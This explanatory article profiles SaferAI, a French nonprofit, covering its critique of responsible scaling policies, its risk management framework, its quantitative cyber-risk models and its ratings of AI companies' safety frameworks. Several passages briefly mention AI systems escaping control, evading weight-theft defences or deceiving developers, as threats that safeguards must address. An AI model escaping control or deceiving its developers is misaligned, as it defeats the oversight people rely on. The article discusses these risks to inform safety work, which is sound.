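# SaferAI: the French nonprofit that rates frontier AI companies' risk management

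## SaferAI's origins, funding and case against responsible scaling policies

SaferAI is a nonprofit in Paris that works on risk management for advanced AI. Its staff model how AI systems could cause serious harm, grade AI companies on how well they guard against it, and help write European and international rules. Nearly all of this work is based on the belief that companies building "frontier" AI (the most capable models of the day) should start from the methods that aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries already have for keeping risk down, instead of inventing their own.

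Siméon Campos founded SaferAI. According to his Foresight Institute speaker profile, *Simeon Campos*, he worked for a year on a language-model startup in 2021 and co-founded EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that has trained hundreds of students in AI safety. He also became a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European technical standards. Adam Gleave, one of SaferAI's funders, dates its start to 2023 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects and publicly explain their grants. The legal entity may be slightly older. SaferAI's web page for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) lists SaferAI as a registered nonprofit with a French registration number and a Paris address, but gives no registration date.

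Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, has probably handed over its daily management, and Henry Papadatos is his likeliest successor. In April 2025 a conference page, SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), called Campos both chief executive and executive director, while the Foresight Institute lists him as president. That August, in a recorded talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said he had founded SaferAI and was running it. The OECD's profile page, *Siméon Campos*, now lists him only as founder and board member. The OECD page *Henry Papadatos* lists Papadatos as managing director, but it seems old, because it describes a document SaferAI published in February 2025 as still in progress. Stronger evidence is that Papadatos is an author of all three of the most recent publications on SaferAI's site, from July to September 2026, while Campos is not an author of any of them.

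The wider team, as Manifund listed it around the start of 2025, came mostly from outside AI. Malcolm Murray, head of research, had more than ten years in risk management and had been a managing vice president at the consultancy Gartner. James Gealy, who led standards work, had been an engineer in aviation. Chloe Touzet, in charge of policy, had spent five years as a researcher at the OECD. Gábor Szórád, head of product, had managed teams of more than 8,000 people. Cornelia Kutterer, formerly Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, advised the team.

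### The policies Campos objected to

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company says how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Under most of these policies, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it develops or deploys the model further.

In 2023 such a policy was commonly called a "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, where "scaling" means training larger models with more computing power. The term came out of work by ARC Evals (now METR), which tested models for dangerous abilities. According to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, an RSP specifies the level of ability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling models until those protections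 improve.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI safety levels" (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, the level for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to test for such abilities during training, to meet security and deployment requirements for each level, and to pause scaling if its protections fell behind its models. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training ASL-3 models.

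### The critique of October 2023

Campos responded about five weeks later with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), which he posted under the forum name simeon_c days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where RSPs were on the agenda. By then he had worked on AI standards for about ten months, alongside risk specialists from the car and medical-device industries, and had spent four to six months reading the safety standards of dangerous industries, especially nuclear power.

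Campos defines managing a risk as showing that it lies below an acceptable level. By this definition, somebody has to say what level is acceptable, and "we don't know" counts as a failure, because nobody can show that an unknown risk is small. In the ordinary procedure, an organisation first sets its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. It then lists the possible harms, estimates each one, and adds safeguards until every estimate falls within the tolerance. After that, it monitors the risks and reports to the people who bear them. Campos's model was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years. The best operating plants achieve about one in a million years.

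By this standard, RSPs lack the first step. They name worrying abilities but do not say how much risk the company accepts. Campos gave the example of a danger threshold proposed by ARC Evals, which a model would cross if it let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with doctorates could without AI. Without a stated risk tolerance, there is no basis for choosing "most people" rather than, say, a tenth of them, and a model that stays below the threshold has not been shown to be safe.

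Vague wording makes this worse. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world or get past simple measures against stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. The vagueness also weakens accountability, because if a company calls an event unlikely and it then happens, outsiders cannot tell bad management from bad luck.

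Campos also found no systematic search for unforeseen risks. The companies chose some dangers and tested for those. But nuclear accidents surprised the engineers. At Fukushima many things failed at once, and at Chernobyl the staff had not believed such an accident was possible. Campos said RSPs would miss, for example, risks from several abilities interacting.

Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue with a dangerous system if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Every company thinks it is the careful one, so any of them could use the clause as an excuse. He granted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it. He also objected to the name "responsible scaling", which implies, before anyone has run the tests, that scaling will continue and can be done responsibly. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary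 Safety Commitments", with a notice that they were no basis for regulation, because he feared that governments would mistake a weak industry document for a sufficient one and write it into law.

The post's points about tolerance and wording hold when checked against the policies themselves. Its most alarming number has much weaker support. Campos reported that forecasters and safety researchers "around me" put the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several times 1%, and as high as 5%, but he did not say how many people he asked or how he chose them. Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and no catastrophe has followed. That hardly tests the estimate, because even with a 5% yearly risk, the chance of no catastrophe so far would have been more than 90%.

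His comparison also makes the alternative look somewhat better than it is. He compared the RSPs with ISO 31000, which lets each organisation choose its own risk criteria, so a company could follow the standard fully while tolerating very high risk. Campos reported that risk experts in the medical-device industry consider the ISO standards extremely weak. Nuclear engineers also understand their reactors far better than anyone understands a language model. Campos's answer to this last point was that nuclear engineers in the 1970s had hardly any failures to count either, and got better at estimating risk with practice. He proposed that independent forecasters and risk experts test whether Anthropic's policy was adequate by estimating how likely a state such as China or Russia is to steal an ASL-3 model, and what the consequences would be. SaferAI later took up both parts of his argument, the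 procedure in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) and the estimation in its models of cyber risk.

### What the defenders answered

Defenders of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) conceded more than the tone of the debate suggests. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre that ARC Evals belonged to, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. He claimed only that Anthropic's RSP made certain protections urgent and raised the odds of a pause if they came too slowly. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* as a concrete proposal that governments could enact, which he said campaigners for an AI pause lacked.

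Hubinger also replied under Campos's post within hours. He found the post frustrating because he agreed that current RSPs were insufficient and thought nobody's disagreement depended on this. He cared more about whether putting RSPs into law early would make better laws easier or harder to pass later, and he thought it would make them easier. He expected AI to keep growing in economic importance, which would create more chances to legislate, so he thought Campos's worry made sense only if there was very little time left.

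These replies answer at least the substance of the complaint about the name, since a policy with conditions for stopping allows for not scaling. In Christiano's case, they also answer the charge that RSPs were a substitute for regulation. They don't address the missing risk tolerance, the vague wording or the lack of a systematic search. Hubinger conceded that RSPs were insufficient and turned to politics, which is fair if politics is the real disagreement, but doesn't answer the technical criticism.

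At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, the responsible scaling policy became the basis of the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others released before the Paris summit.

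The text of the Seoul pledge includes part of what Campos had asked for, because it refers to intolerable risk and to stopping. But it lets each company define the threshold as an ability instead of a probability. In an August 2025 talk, Campos said that companies other than Meta almost never publicly describe the scenarios they worry about, and that none says in advance, for all its risks, which test result would make it stop. His objections to the substance of the policies have therefore held up well, but Hubinger has so far been closer to right about the politics. In its 2025 Code of Practice, the EU asked companies for risk scenarios and estimates, and Campos called the code a major success. Weak voluntary policies did not prevent a stronger text, at least in Europe, though it is unclear whether they helped bring it about.

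### Funding

The fullest public account of SaferAI's finances is its request on Manifund for $300,000. SaferAI planned to use the money to hire machine-learning researchers to work with Murray on risk models, pay part-time senior staff and advisers for more of their time, and fund a pool of research assistants. It would also start paying Campos a salary; until then he had lived on other grants. The leadership thought SaferAI could use more than €2 million in total.

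Gleave, who heads the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, had about $125,000 left to give through Manifund and gave most of it to SaferAI, around a quarter of his whole budget on the site. Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI*, a grant database entry, lists the amount as $100,000. His reasons were that SaferAI had quickly become a reputable and informed source on AI risk management and standards, that its team had varied and relevant experience, and that it knew the policymakers who would have to use its research. He added that he had not searched widely for alternatives and did not claim this was the best use of the money. He knew Campos only from a chat or two a year at conferences.

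Gleave worried about SaferAI's management because its leaders were inexperienced and it was growing fast while working on standards, ratings and policy advice at the same time. According to the Manifund page, many of the staff were also junior, and the senior people had mostly made their careers in neighbouring fields, so the team had the skills it needed but they were spread across different people. SaferAI told Gleave that it would try a narrower focus over the following six months.

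SaferAI does not seem to have narrowed its work for long. In autumn 2025 it was looking for a chief operating officer to run fundraising, hiring and operations. The advert, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*, set targets of raising more than $1 million within six months and cutting the executive director's direct reports from five to three. The role was at least an attempt to address the problem Gleave had named. By 2026 SaferAI had added AI model testing to its work, and the Effective Altruism jobs board listed a vacancy for an engineer in Paris, London or San Francisco to build secure infrastructure for the testing.

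The largest grant on public record comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $311,000 for SaferAI. Of this, $90,000 was an advance awarded before the round ended, and $111,000 was a matching pledge, which SaferAI can collect only if other donors also give. Three evaluators on what the fund calls its Freedom Track accounted for $307,000 of the total, while the six on the main track recommended nothing.

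SaferAI has not named its other donors and, according to Manifund, cannot publish a detailed list of its funders "for various reasons". It has said only that it has several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety world, and that it might say more in private.

SaferAI does not name some of its donors, which is awkward for an organisation that marks companies down for what they keep to themselves. It grades published documents against published criteria, so a reader who distrusts a score can check it against the company's policy. Money would more plausibly influence earlier choices, such as which criteria to use and how to weight them, and to judge those a reader needs to know who the donors are. Tallinn, a named donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and was an early investor in DeepMind, and SaferAI grades both companies. No sign has emerged that he ever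 influenced a grade, and because his grant is public, readers can take the connection into account, which they cannot do for the unnamed donors.

SaferAI also advises AI companies, and it co-wrote the safety framework of one of them, G42 of Abu Dhabi, as Campos mentioned in his talk. Without a list of SaferAI's income, outsiders cannot tell whether such companies pay it. In 2023 Campos wanted the people who assess Anthropic's risks to be chosen by an independent body "free of any conflict of interest". SaferAI cannot show that it meets that standard itself until it names its funders.

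## How SaferAI says AI risk should be managed and estimated

In February 2025 Campos, Papadatos and four co-authors published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as an alternative to the policies Campos had criticised. SaferAI also takes its criteria for rating companies from this paper. The framework builds on the procedure Campos had recommended in 2023 and makes named people responsible for carrying it out. Much of the framework comes from other industries. The part specific to AI is the step where the company has to turn a limit on harm into test scores it can measure.

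### From a list of dangers to a stopping rule

The company starts with dangers that the research literature already describes. It may leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or doesn't apply to its model, and it has to record why. To find dangers that nobody has described, it uses open-ended red teaming, in which testers from inside and outside the company probe a model without a fixed list. SaferAI's example is a model that can read very long texts. A company that had considered only what the model learned in training would miss that users can give it dangerous knowledge afterwards.

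For the most severe and probable harms, the company then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a harm, with estimates for the steps where possible. Nuclear engineers build such models by following an initial fault forwards to its possible consequences (an event tree) and tracing an accident backwards to its possible causes (a fault tree).

Next the company sets its risk tolerance, ideally as a yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the company can set a maximum probability for a described event. SaferAI's example is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is only an illustration, but it is lax, because a company that ran the full 10% risk every year would more likely than not see such damage within seven years. By comparison, US aviation rules allow less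 than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

SaferAI thinks regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. Since no regulator had done so for AI, SaferAI wanted companies to set and document their own, and to justify any large departure from what other industries accept. A company could still choose a high tolerance, as it can under ISO 31000, but if it published the number, outsiders could at least object to it.

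No test measures a yearly probability of disaster, so the company needs stand-ins. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks on it that fail. The company sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold, or development stops until they do.

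SaferAI illustrates the rule with an invented pair of thresholds for cyberattacks. The KRI threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The KCI threshold is level 3 on a published scale of how well a company protects its model against theft. Together they should keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. A company whose model scores 50% can carry on, while one whose model scores 62% needs level 3 security or has to stop.

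The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on each other, so any two of them fix the third. If the company halved its tolerance to 0.5%, it would need either better security when the model scores 60% or the same security at a lower score. SaferAI adds that few safeguards exist against the gravest harms, so in practice companies will mostly have to limit capabilities. The example covers only theft, so a real policy would need another KCI for customers who misuse the model through the company's own service.

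The framework sorts safeguards into three kinds:

- Containment measures stop people from stealing a model, and stop the model itself from escaping control.
- Deployment measures limit misuse and accidents once people can use the model. They include filters on inputs and outputs, and identity checks on customers. A company could measure them by counting how many interactions per month get past its safeguards.
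- Assurance processes give positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm. Past a certain point, tests can no longer show that a model is too weak to do damage, so the company needs another kind of evidence, for example from reading the model's internal workings well enough to detect deception.

Campos and his co-authors concede that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for language models. Taken literally, the if-then rule would stop any company that came to need one. But under the framework, such companies should also have a credible plan for developing assurance processes, so it is unclear whether a company with a plan but no process may continue.

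SaferAI recommends that AI companies adopt the governance structure common in large firms. Each risk has an owner among the senior managers. A chief risk officer advises and challenges those managers but owns no risks, so the person checking a decision is not the one under pressure to meet a deadline. The board oversees them all. Internal auditors report to the board, and outside auditors provide expertise that the internal ones lack. Staff need a way to report problems anonymously, and the company should tell the public what risks it creates and how it makes decisions about them.

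Most of this work should happen before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and a company with a finished model and a release date will feel commercial pressure to cut corners. The company can set its risk tolerance, build its risk models and choose its thresholds before the model exists. It can also use scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, to predict which thresholds the model will cross. During training, it then only has to measure the KRIs and do open-ended red teaming, and it keeps monitoring after release. Doing most of the work early is a sensible answer to the worry that risk management delays products, but it depends on accurate predictions.

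### Putting a number on a scenario

SaferAI could not justify the numbers in its own Cybench example. Campos and his co-authors admitted that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk within tolerance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to start doing so.

They first choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity their categories combine in 560 ways, so they keep the combinations that are plausible, mostly have precedents, and seem likely to change with AI. They then calculate the expected damage by multiplying four factors. The numbers below are invented.

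| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | × 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $21.6 million | × 2.16 |

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, reach or number of attempts that comes from using AI. No factor changes dramatically here, but the changes multiply, so the expected damage more than doubles.

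The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose the invented attackers have a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of gaining administrator rights, then a 40% chance of locking the victim's files. Multiplying these gives the 10% in the table. If AI raises the second chance to 60% and the third to 50%, the result is 15%. Estimating each step separately lets defenders see where AI helps the attacker, which they couldn't tell from a single overall estimate.

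The figures in the "without AI" column come from incident records, case studies and threat reports, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether reviewers accept the numbers without checking them, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer.

There is little direct evidence for the "with AI" column, so the team asks experts to reason from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For example, it asks how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if a certain task were the hardest one its AI could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss and revise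 their answers. After that, anyone can use a new model's benchmark score to look up an estimate of the risk.

The last step combines the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly damages.

### A trial on one step of one attack

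SaferAI had already tested the expert stage in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a scenario in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now needs working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts looked at five Cybench exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

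They estimated that the AI models of the time raised the group's chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because the experts, who worked in two groups, disagreed about what the exercises show. One group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that can solve them. The other thought real malware development is much messier than a self-contained exercise, so the AI would add little. On the fourth exercise, the three people in the first group who finished the study gave final answers of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two who finished in the second group both answered 33%.

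The estimates for advanced AI come from five people, who had 15 minutes per exercise. Eleven had agreed to take part, but two could not attend, two left halfway, and the team discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question. Some participants also felt pulled towards a higher estimate each time, because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more hacking exercises would not settle the disagreement. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI.

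### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI applied the whole method in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from hobbyists sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets. It links each factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

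Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary on the forum LessWrong, estimating a scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, which produced most of the results, an AI model estimated how much AI helps attackers. The team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

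In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest rise in hobbyist phishing. Expected damage was much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the models, AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed most in any.

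Human experts and Claude both estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario, and the results depended heavily on who did the estimating. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The experts also became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen, while Claude's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

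In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Claude's stated reason was that current tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, the method takes the average to be the lowest value plus four times the best guess plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $2 million and a range from $1 million to $27 million, so that the average is $6 million. If Claude keeps the best guess but narrows the range to $1–3 million, the average drops to $2 million, although nobody has claimed that a typical attack does less harm. (These figures are invented, but Claude did often narrow lopsided ranges in this way.)

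The authors say that nobody should use the exact numbers for decisions yet, but that the results can help with relative comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. This seems right for comparisons within a scenario, especially the one that humans estimated. In that scenario, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network for attackers without AI, but the order reversed for attackers with late-2025 AI. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the narrowing error distorts results most where the baseline range is most lopsided, so it can change the scenarios' ranking as well as their totals.

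The results are also becoming outdated. "Current AI" in these models means Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks, and OpenAI's o3-high, which solved 12.5% of BountyBench. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of tasks in May 2024, and the best models solved about 20% in early 2025. At that pace, Cybench probably no longer distinguishes between the strongest models of late 2026. BountyBench may still do so, because scores on it had much more room to rise. The method can still produce an estimate for a model that solves every task, but it can't distinguish between two such models. SaferAI says its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation, and it is adding other evidence, such as incident reports and tests in simulated networks.

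### Whether the estimates can be checked

SaferAI defends publishing rough numbers by citing a precedent from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large failures that had worried regulators, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such faults. Jackson and colleagues point out, though, that engineers can largely specify in advance how a reactor might fail, whereas nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

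Fabien, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, doubted that splitting the risk into parts improves the estimate. He suggested showing experts the actual AI system and asking them to estimate the yearly damage directly. He argued that if experts agree on every small question but not on the total, they must disagree with how SaferAI combines the answers, and the calculation hides that disagreement. He also pointed out that more people attack when an attack becomes profitable, and that defenders spend more when losses rise.

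SaferAI's authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. The March trial only partly supports this, since its participants had to ask what defences to assume even for a single step. The authors cited older research in favour of splitting questions up, but lacked the time and money to compare the two approaches themselves. They accepted the point about attackers and defenders, and said the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. Until someone compares the two approaches, there is a stronger case for using SaferAI's method to show where risk comes from than to estimate the total.

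Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to compare SaferAI's method with its main rival, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Four of the authors work at SaferAI and Jackson also led the Berkeley work, so the comparison is not an outside review. Both approaches use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. SaferAI models the steps of one attack, while the Berkeley team models the wider system, including defences, to judge whether the threat crosses a level at which a company or government should act.

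The Berkeley approach thus covers defence, which SaferAI's models hold constant, but it has drawbacks. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. The standard version also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to new defences. Jackson and colleagues favour neither approach. They report no consensus on which structure suits which risk, and warn that two teams modelling the same scenario differently would struggle to compare their results.

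They also question the assumption, common in such models, that factors vary independently. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be linked, and the ten factors in SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms form 45. Estimating all those links would heavily burden the experts, but ignoring the links can make the total wrong even when each individual estimate is right.

The obvious test of a model is to compare its output with past attacks, which SaferAI said in its summary it had not yet done. The workshop's participants said this is hard because sources differ widely on how much damage attacks do, and incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. They also said the baseline is disappearing because fewer and fewer attacks happen without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that controlled studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

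SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such studies. It has also made one that security firms could check against their own data. Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each attacker should carry out noticeably more ransomware attacks of the type that both steals and locks a victim's files.

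## How SaferAI rates companies and checks their safety claims

SaferAI uses its framework to grade AI companies' safety policies and published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024) that Campos wanted the ratings to fill a gap while governments did no such assessments themselves. SaferAI has since published two more rounds using a new method.

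### How the scoring works

SaferAI reads each company's frontier safety framework and scores it on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and risk models.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the risk tolerance, the KRI and KCI thresholds, and the commitment to stop if safeguards fall short.
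- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells the public.

SaferAI scores companies on each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company gets 0% if its policy doesn't mention the practice and 100% if the policy meets the highest possible standard. One criterion, for example, is whether the company describes the most harm it would accept in each area of risk. Meta got 75% because it listed specific outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred only to a "heightened risk of severe harm".

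A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider", because outsiders can hold it to a firm commitment. SaferAI averages the criteria scores within each dimension, weighting each criterion by how important it thinks it is, and then averages the four dimension scores. Anthropic's four scores in the latest round were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which gave it an overall score of 34%.

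Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining every score and suggesting improvements.

### Three rounds

In the first round, SaferAI graded six companies from 0 to 5 based on everything they had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". Campos said xAI got 0 because it had published barely anything about risk management.

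SaferAI introduced the 65 criteria in its second round of ratings, in July 2025. This round covered the companies' frontier safety frameworks, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI had stopped counting other documents because a research paper may describe something a company did only once, and large companies publish far more than small ones. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

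The third round, in a paper that SaferAI revised in March 2026, covers the 12 companies that had published a framework after pledging in Seoul to do so.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
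| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

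Comparisons with the first round are unreliable because the rating method changed. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, to 35%, but the new method accounts for part of the drop. xAI's rise from 0 to 18% is easier to interpret because it published a framework between the two rounds.

The second and third rounds used the same criteria, and only xAI and Google DeepMind changed their policies during the assessment. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency became a statement that it "may" do so. Its two-point fall therefore probably reflects a weaker policy. Google DeepMind also removed some details. For example, it had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and it deleted the number. SaferAI marked it down for such changes, but its total stayed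 at 20%, so it must have gained elsewhere. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point without changing their policies, most likely because SaferAI revised its own scoring, so differences of about a point mean little.

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best-scoring company on each criterion. It is 51%, nearly three times the median, and SaferAI concludes that companies could improve a lot just by adopting what their peers already promise.

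The ceiling is probably a little too low. SaferAI gives 28% for risk analysis, which is OpenAI's score, although other companies beat OpenAI on several of the criteria. Combining the best scores in SaferAI's detailed results gives about 39% for risk analysis and 54% overall, which matches the overall figure in the paper's abstract. SaferAI took the small gap between median and ceiling in risk analysis, 11 percentage points, as a sign that good methods may not exist yet. With the corrected ceiling, the gap is about 22 points, so companies have more to copy from each other than SaferAI suggests.

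### What the policies leave out

Campos's main complaint in 2023 was that companies did not say how much risk they accept, and this is still largely true. No company scores above 22% on setting a risk tolerance. Some describe the harm they have in mind. xAI names more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI names thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither says what probability of such harm it would accept. The safeguards are just as hard to check, because no company commits to a measurable standard such as blocking 99% of attempts to get around them.

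Companies have hardly begun to search for unknown risks. Nine of the 12 score 0% on this, and the other three score 10% or less. OpenAI did better in an earlier version of its policy, which included a team for finding new categories of risk and described the existing list as almost certainly incomplete.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. The median score on measures to protect against this is 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%, for describing what such measures should achieve. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they are working on the problem but give few details. The low scores partly reflect the state of the science, since SaferAI had admitted that nobody could yet give strong guarantees against loss of control.

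That excuse doesn't apply to independent oversight, which banks and airlines have had for decades. Nine companies score 0% on having a senior risk officer, and only Anthropic scores well, with 75%. Seven score 0% on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver clearly give a committee of the board responsibility for these risks. All 12 score 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though that promise would be easy to make.

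### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic has come first in every round, but SaferAI has repeatedly criticised it for weakening its RSP. The first dispute came two weeks after the first ratings. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as more flexible and nuanced, and kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. SaferAI called the update a step backwards because it replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved the company from "moderate" to "weak".

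In May 2025, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic narrowed its security commitments so that they no longer covered some threats from insiders. Campos criticised the timing. If a company loosens a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to trust the remaining ones. SaferAI also found that the new version of the commitments, 2.2, set no security or deployment requirements for ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and it was about to release its first.

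Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. This is a form of the "white knight clause" that Campos had objected to in 2023.

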